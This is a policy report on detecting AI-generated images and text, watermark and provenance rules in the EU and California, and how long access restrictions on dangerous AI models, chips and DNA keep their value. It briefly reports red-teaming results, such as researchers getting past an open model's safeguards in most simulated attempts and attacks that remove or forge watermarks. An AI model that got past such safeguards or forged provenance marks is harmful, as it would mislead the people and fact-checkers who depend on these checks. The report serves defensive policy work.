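*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The 600 pictures had circulated online, many as evidence for false claims.

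| Detectors | AI pictures caught | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialised visual detectors (average) | 28% | 12% |
| Six AI models trained to analyse forgeries (average) | 39% | 18% |
| Eight general-purpose AI models (average) | 52% | 6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best overall | 60% | 2% |

If the newspaper checked 1,000 pictures, 100 of them AI-made, an average specialised detector would flag about 28 of the AI pictures and 104 genuine ones. Gemini would flag 60 of the AI pictures and 14 genuine ones.

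The specialised detectors had done much better on older collections. One averaged 95 percent across eight of them but scored 61 percent on this one, where guessing would score 50. Small edits were especially hard to spot. In one real case, somebody used AI to erase two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. The collection includes only fakes that somebody exposed or disclosed, so detectors may do even worse on the ones nobody noticed.

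General-purpose models can use background information about events to detect fake images. One identified a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames as fake partly by using the fact that the sign had survived the fire. That kind of information wouldn't help with a picture of a queue that formed this morning.

*Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that the routine processing pictures often undergo online lowered trained detectors' scores by 19 to 27 points. It also warns that a false accusation can harm someone when journalists or moderators rely on these tools. New generators also keep appearing, and 12 of the 26 in *AIGI-26* date from 2026.

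### How well watermarks hold up

Watermark designers have an advantage over detector designers because they choose the signal their software looks for, but attackers can still remove or forge marks. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 watermarks against 34 kinds of alteration, producing more than 2.8 million images. Some watermarks that withstood ordinary distortion were highly vulnerable to one kind of deliberate attack. A single robustness score would hide this, so a standard needs separate scores for ordinary handling and for attacks.

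False-alarm rates need testing too. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) used 100 unmarked images to set detection thresholds for a 1 percent false-alarm rate. On 500 new images, four of the methods averaged about 2 percent. The error isn't surprising, because a threshold set from 100 images depends on the one or two with the highest scores. But at that rate, a website that checked a million genuine photographs would wrongly label about 20,000 of them instead of 10,000. The quadrillion-to-one figure for Pixel Seal is only a calculation, and a standard shouldn't rely on it until somebody has tested the detector on many real photographs.

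Even so, marks are useful against people who don't try to hide what they have done. In October Google said that more than 180 billion items carried SynthID, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Fact-checkers already use watermarks found in circulating pictures, and these provided some of the evidence behind the labels in Yu and colleagues' collection. But there is little evidence on how much misuse the marks prevent.

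### Limits that engineering can't remove

A text watermark needs places where the model could reasonably have chosen another word. Short passages, factual statements, computer code and human writing that the model has lightly proofread have few of these. Suppose an unmarked text agrees with the key at half of its free choices and a marked one at 60 percent. With 200 free choices, about one unmarked text in 350 would match the key as well as a typical marked one, compared with about one in 100 million with 800 free choices.

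Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its mark completely but that replacing every word will. A detected mark shows only that Claude was probably involved. For example, a student who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it will hand in a marked text.

There is a mathematical limit on how well software can detect unmarked AI pictures from their content alone. The share of AI pictures it catches, minus the share of genuine photographs it wrongly flags, can't exceed the statistical distance between the two kinds of picture. That distance is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. If generators improved until the distance was 0.1, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of genuine photographs could catch at most 11 percent of AI pictures. Nobody knows whether generators will get that close. The limit doesn't apply to watermarks, which make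 AI pictures different on purpose, or to an editor who phones the place shown in a picture to check what happened.

### What a missing mark is worth

Anyone can now upload a file to Google's SynthID detector, which covers marks from four companies. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that a clean scan can't prove that a person made the file.

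How much a clean scan is worth depends on two numbers. Let c be the share of AI pictures that come from generators that add a mark, and d the share of those marks that the detector still finds. Suppose that before checking, the picture editor thinks the queue photograph is equally likely to be genuine or AI-made. If the scan finds nothing, the chance that AI made the photograph is

(1 − cd) / (2 − cd).

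This ignores false alarms, which barely change the result.

| Marks the detector still finds | Chance of AI if every generator adds a mark | Chance of AI if 60% of AI pictures get a mark |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 29% |
| 95% | 5% | 30% |
| 80% | 17% | 34% |
| 50% | 33% | 41% |

If every generator adds a mark, a fall in the detection rate from 95 to 50 percent raises the chance that an apparently unmarked photograph is fake from one in 20 to one in three. The editor sees "no mark found" in both cases, so the detector also has to display its current detection rate.

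If only 60 percent of AI pictures get a mark, a clean scan is not very reassuring. Even with a perfect detector, a picture that scans clean would still have a 29 percent chance of being fake, and a better watermark can't fix this. Someone who wants to deceive the newspaper may also choose a generator that adds no mark, which would make a clean scan worth even less than the last column suggests.

### The EU's marking rules

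The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm Cobalt, and companies don't have to mark content that was already circulating in August. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

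The law firm Reed Smith notes that open-source AI systems must comply too, though the official guidelines treat components, such as a standalone model, separately. Regulators can therefore pursue a company that releases an open image generator, but they will struggle to find everyone who runs a copy without the mark.

Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which is voluntary and has around 190 signatories. For most images, audio and video, it requires a signed record and an invisible watermark. For plain text, it requires only a watermark and exempts passages shorter than 200 tokens, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) estimates at roughly 150 words.

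Two parts of the code are worth copying. First, a company may use a different method, or only one method, if it can prove to the authorities that the results are at least as good. A better watermark can therefore replace an old one without a new code. Second, a company may retire a detector only if the replacement works at least as well and still recognises content the company marked earlier. If the company closes, it must give its detector to the authorities so that they can check old files.

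The code is much weaker on what happens when marks fail. It sets no minimum detection rate. Companies must test their marks before launch and "regularly" afterwards, but the code does not specify how often, and they may use their own tests until recognised ones exist. A company whose detection rate had fallen to 50 percent could argue that its mark was still as good as the technology allowed. The European Commission says its AI Office will review the code at least every two years, which is a long interval because a dozen notable generators can appear in a single year.

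The code also makes detection without marks optional, because the technology isn't mature, and lets companies restrict access to text detectors that might mislead people. Anthropic offers its text detector to regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and similar organisations, and to some business customers. Restricting access should reduce false accusations, but it leaves ordinary readers unable to check a text themselves.

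### California's staged dates

California's AI Transparency Act, which also took effect on 2 August 2026, covers generators with more than a million monthly users. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), their providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and provide a free public detection tool. The National Law Review points out that the law doesn't cover text.

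The California Legislature's 2025 amendment places new duties on large online platforms and sites that offer AI models for download from 1 January 2027, and on makers of cameras and recorders a year later. It requires platforms to look for provenance data that follows "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body. Because it doesn't name C2PA, lawmakers won't have to amend it when a better specification appears.

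Platforms must start looking for provenance records a year before new cameras have to support them, and people will keep using older phones for years after that. Most genuine photographs in 2027 will probably have no record, so platforms shouldn't treat a missing one as suspicious.

In August the legislature was considering a rewrite, Senate Bill 1000, whose findings say that "AI provenance technology is still developing". According to TechInformed, the bill would remove the one-million-user threshold and replace the detection tool with one that verifies disclosures. A law that required a result instead of a particular kind of tool would need fewer such rewrites.

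### How C2PA handles old signatures

A signature is useful only if readers can trust whoever made it. C2PA therefore publishes a list of approved certificate issuers, which it introduced with version 2.0 of its standard in January 2024 (C2PA, 2025). A product has to pass a security evaluation before one of these issuers will give it a certificate.

C2PA retired an older, interim list in stages, much as cryptographers deprecate an algorithm before disallowing it. Under its timeline, C2PA accepted new certificates onto the list until the end of 2025 and froze it on 1 January 2026. Before the freeze, the official checking website showed records signed with certificates on the list as trusted but warned that they used an older version of the trust model. Holders of certificates already on the list can still use them to sign files until the certificates expire.

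Old photographs would become unverifiable as the certificates behind them expired, unless their records were time-stamped. When a program signs a record, an approved outside service can add a time-stamp by signing the date. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, which supports the standard, software can then confirm that the certificate was valid on that date, even if it has since expired. A photograph from 2026 can therefore remain verifiable in 2036.

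Time-stamps don't solve the problem of stolen keys. If a thief steals a key in March and the issuer revokes the certificate in June, false records the thief signs in between will have correct time-stamps that predate the revocation. The issuer should also publish the date of the theft, so that software can reject everything signed after it.

The time-stamps use public-key cryptography, so someone who derived a time-stamp service's private key could backdate a false record. Archives that want to rely on today's records in 2036 should therefore add new time-stamps, using a post-quantum algorithm, before the old algorithm fails.

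### Sample clauses

A standard for marking AI pictures might include the following clauses, with numbers for a committee to adjust.

1. The public detection tool finds the mark in at least 90 percent of marked pictures after the ordinary kinds of handling in Annex B. It wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 genuine photographs.
2. Annex A lists the approved methods. A technical body can add or remove a method within 30 days without amending the standard.
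3. Every three months an independent laboratory tests each method on 1,000 newly marked pictures and 10,000 genuine photographs, and publishes both error rates. It tests resistance to removal and forgery separately, and gives the details only to the provider and the regulator.
4. If the detection rate falls below 90 percent, the provider starts replacing the mark. If it falls below 80 percent, or if nobody completes the test, the method's approval for new pictures ends within 60 days.
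5. The provider keeps its old detectors working for at least 20 years. Each result shows which version of the mark the tool found and how reliable that version was in its latest test.
6. The tool never presents a missing mark as evidence that a picture is genuine. If a signed record and a watermark contradict each other, it shows both.

With 10,000 genuine photographs, the laboratory can accept up to four false alarms and still be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. The limit has to apply to the whole tool, because if the tool ran ten old detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, about 1 percent of genuine photographs would set off at least one of them.

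If the detection rate falls by three points a quarter, the provider has ten months between the two levels in clause 4, but may spend up to three of them waiting for the next test. A provider that needs a year to replace its mark should start at 95 percent. A new attack could cut the rate suddenly, so the provider should have a second approved method ready.

The standard does not require a mark to survive every deliberate attack, because perhaps no existing method could. It would protect readers against careless sharing and casual misuse, and they should be told this.

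Clause 6 covers a case that *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* examines. A photograph might have a valid signature and a record that doesn't mention AI, while its pixels contain an AI generator's watermark. A tool that checked only the record would wrongly reassure the editor.

### When to withdraw a failing mark

A mark that often fails can be worse than none if people have stopped using their own judgment. Uuk reports that Ashley Casovan, who works on AI governance at the professional association IAPP, expects people to move from making educated guesses about pictures to looking for a verified symbol. Readers who get used to the symbol may believe an unlabelled fake more readily than if there were no labels at all.

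But a provider doesn't have to withdraw everything at once, because a detected mark can remain useful evidence long after a missing one has stopped being useful. In the last row of the table, the detector finds half of the marks and only 60 percent of AI pictures carry one, so a clean scan still leaves a 41 percent chance that the queue photograph is fake. But if the tool wrongly flags only one genuine photograph in 1,000, a picture in which it finds a mark has an over 99 percent chance of being made by AI. The provider should stop showing "no mark found" to the public and go on reporting the marks it finds.

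Forgery is a reason to withdraw those reports too. Somebody who wants readers to dismiss a genuine photograph could add a false mark to it. If 5 percent of the genuine photographs that the newspaper checks have forged marks, the chance that a marked picture is AI-made falls to 86 percent. A newspaper that trusted the mark would then suppress real evidence, because one in seven of the pictures it flagged would be genuine. Once testers can forge a mark reliably, the provider should stop treating it as proof of AI generation, whatever its detection rate.

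The EU's code allows companies to restrict access to unreliable text detectors, but it has no similar provision for image watermarks, and it ties retiring a detector to having a replacement, which may not exist. A company whose image watermark is failing should be able to withdraw the detector from the public but keep it available to fact-checkers, who can weigh a doubtful result against other evidence.

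The newspaper needs a fallback that doesn't depend on marks. For the queue photograph, that could be as simple as sending a reporter to the branch.

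## Access controls: how long a restriction keeps its value

An access control can fail even if nobody gets past it, because the people it keeps out may find the same thing elsewhere. A company that offers its most dangerous AI model only to vetted customers, a government that limits chip exports and a supplier that screens orders for synthetic DNA all rely on the same threat assumption, that the people they turn away can't get an equivalent from somebody else.

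A restriction loses most of its value when an unrestricted substitute appears. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the period before the substitute appears an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner observes that the best model costs more to train each year, but that matching any given level of ability gets much cheaper once somebody has reached it. A rule aimed at the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at any time, can therefore concentrate on a few huge computing centres. A rule against a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year, and may have to cover owners of gaming computers within a couple of years. Toner supports delaying the spread of such abilities, but not a policy that depends on stopping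 it forever. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had also urged governments to reduce the harm from any given level of AI's spread, as well as trying to control the spread itself.

### How far behind open models are

For AI models, the buffer is about as long as the open-weight lag, the time between a capability's appearance in a closed model and in one anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag on an index of general ability. For each open model, Raschka measured the time from the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high to the day the open model's weights became public.

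When the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, it was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. Standard-setters need the 64-day figure, though people usually quote the 93-day one, because a restriction on Fable 5.1's general abilities that began on the day of its release would have been in place for 64 days before an equivalent appeared.

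Other groups have measured the lag in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index that Epoch AI builds from hacking tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used 70 short tasks and its simulated networks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared both general and hacking ability.

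| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months by mid-October |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months at release |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months at release |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months at release |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months at release |

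The first two rows seem to show that open models are further behind at hacking than at other tasks, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. Some of the difference comes from timing, because GLM-5.3 had been out since August when Barry measured the lag. Scores in Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put GLM-5.3 just above a closed model from March, so its lag at release was closer to five months. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Barry's estimate and may have shortened the lag again.

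The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train their models on published questions or very similar ones.

Two models with the same score on Epoch AI's hacking index may not be equally useful to a criminal. The index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can build an attack on a known weakness. A real attacker also has to find the weakness and reach a victim. Some scores also rest on only a few tests.

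Other omissions make open models look safer than they are. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated their capabilities because it didn't try to get the best performance from each one, whereas criminals can adapt a downloaded model for as long as they like. Open models also have weaker safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64 percent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's maker, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards rarely hindered its tests of other open models.

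The lag has clearly narrowed to four to seven months, from the six to ten months AISI measured for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. A planner worried about hacking should count on no more than four months.

### One model at two levels of access

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix important software before criminals had a similar model, and it said the model's abilities would soon spread.

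By June Anthropic was offering one underlying model at two levels. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic limited it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and planned a broader programme for trusted users. Most customers lose little because the arrangement restricts only certain requests. But it adds the threat assumption that the software can recognise a dangerous request however it is worded.

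OpenAI similarly restricts its GPT-6 Cyber model to authorised security researchers, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). Z.ai's restriction was much shorter. The company withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Glasswing's partners found flaws very quickly, with more than 10,000 serious ones found by 22 May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the difficulty had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching them. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's index scores GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview, but Fasano and colleagues treat its arrival as the end of the head start.

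Few of the fixes that outsiders can count were ready by then. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that Anthropic's public list had 37,966 findings in November but marked only 217 as fixed. Since September the list had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The true number of repairs is certainly higher, because the list covers only open-source software and, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, omits whatever companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly patch in their own products. But for the volunteers who maintain much open-source software, the buffer seems to have produced a long list of problems and not enough help with them.

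A security fix can itself help attackers if it reaches users slowly. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could work out attacks on the Firefox browser from fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. The model failed against Google's Chrome. Both browsers now update every week, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough.

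Whether the restriction prevented much harm is disputed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open from the start, since little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of critical flaws and reported hacks followed. Lambert still largely holds the view but is "nervous about it". Both months are weak evidence, the quiet one because attacks lag behind new tools and the bad one because defenders were also using AI to look for flaws.

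### A six-month lag and a nine-month programme

Suppose the bank has 900 systems to patch against attacks that a restricted model has made possible. At 100 systems a month, the work takes nine months. If an open model with the same abilities arrives after six months, 300 systems are still unpatched. The last column adds up the time each system stays unpatched after the open model arrives.

| Situation | Systems exposed when the substitute arrives | Total exposure |
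|---|---|---|
| The bank starts at once | 300 | 450 system-months |
| The bank starts two months late | 500 | 1,250 system-months |
| The bank starts at once, but the lag is four months | 500 | 1,250 system-months |
| The bank starts at once and patches 150 a month | 0 | None |
| The bank starts at once, and the restriction lasts three months longer | 300 | 450 system-months |

Extending the restriction doesn't help, because attackers no longer need the restricted model. The bank can reduce the damage by first patching the systems that matter most. If attacks on 200 systems could cause most of the harm, it can finish patching those in two months, well within even a short lag.

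The bank could also start sooner. Toner notes that a clear forecast of a dangerous ability lengthens the buffer. If evaluators had warned the bank three months before the restricted model appeared, and the bank had acted on the warning, it would have finished on the day the substitute arrived. The bank can list its systems, train staff and arrange a way to install patches quickly without access to the model.

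### Chip limits that stay still

The US export rules of October 2022 restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reduced the data speed on its versions for China and kept selling them. A year later, the Commerce Department replaced the data-speed limit with one on performance relative to chip size, and the new limits were broad enough to cover a top gaming card. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computed more slowly but had fast memory, so it was still good at running AI models.

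In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20, and that summer it agreed to grant them. In January 2026 it agreed to consider exports of the much faster H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal as before. Within about three years, officials had tightened the limits after companies designed around them and had loosened them for a stronger chip.

Like the compute thresholds in AI laws, a fixed chip limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If a country's permitted chips provide only an eighth of the computing power that a dangerous ability requires, and that requirement halves every eight months, the country can reach the ability in 24 months without buying more chips. At the faster pace Cotra estimated for Anthropic, it would take eight to ten months.

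This makes chip limits a poor way to keep a fixed ability from a small group, but they may still keep a rival state behind the frontier. Toner calls them useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many players can build the largest computing centres. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. This gap is consistent with the limits having some effect, although American companies also spend far more on chips.

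On Robert Wiblin's podcast, Toner said there had been very little agreement on the goal of these controls. Without a goal, nobody can tell when a limit has stopped working. If the goal is a lead at the frontier, the rule could set the limit at a fraction of the best available chip's performance and recalculate it every year. Companies would then know how the limit will change, and the rule would stop covering ordinary chips as better ones appeared.

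### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Toner cites this screening as one thing governments should strengthen during an adaptation buffer, because a person who has learned something dangerous from an AI model still needs materials. Better AI therefore makes screening more valuable, as long as that person can't buy from a supplier that doesn't screen.

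Screening also needs a minimum length, because short pieces of DNA from harmless organisms can match DNA from dangerous ones by chance. In 2024 a White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened orders of at least 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA. The minimum was to fall to 50 in October 2026, which would have given suppliers more than two years to improve their software.

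In May 2025, however, an executive order required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed that deadline. Suppliers lost the settled date they had been working towards. The October 2026 date in the old framework therefore does not show that the shorter limit is in force, and a laboratory has to check the current rules and ask its supplier what it screens. An order to replace safety rules should keep the old requirements, including any scheduled tightening, in force until the new ones begin.

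The 2024 schedule also had no trigger for changes in technology. Researchers have shown that AI-designed sequences can get past some screening software, and that updated versions catch most of them. A fixed length limit doesn't address this, so a framework should also require regular independent tests of the software and a deadline for installing updates.

### Sample clauses

A standard for vetted access to an AI model might include these clauses, with provisional numbers.

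1. The restriction applies to a named ability, such as attacking a well-defended network without expert help, and not to everything the model can do.
2. Every month an independent tester compares the restricted model with the best downloadable one, using unpublished tests. If the downloadable model succeeds at least 90 percent as often, at no more than twice the cost, the tester declares it a substitute.
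3. Work on the defensive list in Annex A starts on the first day. Every item has an owner and a finishing date within four months.
4. Sixty days after the tester declares a substitute, the company opens the ability to any customer who has proved their identity, and monitors its use. This clause never requires or permits the company to publish the model's weights.
5. The restriction can continue for another six months if the company shows that attackers would gain something substantial from the wider access in clause 4 that the substitute doesn't give them. A body with no financial interest in the model decides, and publishes its reasons.
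6. The company publishes its criteria for access and answers each application within ten working days. Applicants can appeal to the body in clause 5.

Annex A might begin with these tasks:

- patch internet-facing systems at hospitals, utilities and banks
- pay for staff to check and repair flaws in widely used open-source software
- cut the time between publishing a repair and delivering it to users
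- rehearse recovery from a large attack.

Ending the restriction shouldn't depend on completing the list. If a substitute arrives before defenders have finished, keeping the restriction won't protect them and may keep a useful tool from defenders who are behind. An unfinished item should instead lead to emergency measures, such as disconnecting an unpatched system from the internet.

If nobody declares a substitute, the restriction stays in force. It works like a safety duty, so it shouldn't end just because a committee didn't meet. But a tester could miss a substitute, so the company should have to pass the test in clause 5 at least once a year.

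### Restrictions that outlast their purpose

People who benefit from a restriction will find reasons to keep it. Organisations with early access to a model can find flaws in their own products months before smaller competitors can. The AI company benefits too, because it chooses who gets access and can charge more for a model that few others can offer. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, strict controls are very expensive to enforce, and nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI has no equally scarce ingredient once the weights are public.

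Restrictions can also leave out the people who most need help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a critic's point that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week but a hospital can't. The critic was arguing against releasing dangerous models openly, but the point also supports giving hospitals early access to restricted ones, since about 50 partners can't patch the world's software by themselves.

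These are good arguments for an end condition and an outside decision-maker, but not for no restriction at all. Anthropic opened most of its restricted model's abilities to the public within about two months, so companies sometimes loosen their own restrictions. But it was not required to, and another company could have waited much longer.

### Ending a restriction too early

On the other hand, companies could use a rival's open release as an excuse to drop their safeguards. If every company drops its safeguards once a rival's open model nearly matches its own, the least careful company decides when all of them do. AISI points out that an open release is irreversible, because people can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it.

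An open model may also be a much weaker substitute than it looks. On Epoch AI's hacking index in October, GLM-5.3 scored 160 and the best closed models scored 171. Someone who released a model scoring 171 because one scoring 160 was already available would have given attackers a real improvement. Open models lag about twice as far behind closed ones on private benchmarks as on public ones, so anyone relying on public benchmarks could conclude months too soon that a substitute exists.

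This is why clause 2 compares success and cost on unpublished tests and clause 4 does not extend to releasing the weights. A company that widens access through its own service can still watch for misuse, ban a customer or reverse the decision. It can also keep restricting its next model, which will again be ahead of open models. Defenders then get a new buffer with each generation, but at the current lag each buffer may last only a few months, so they need staff and money for patching in place before the next one begins.
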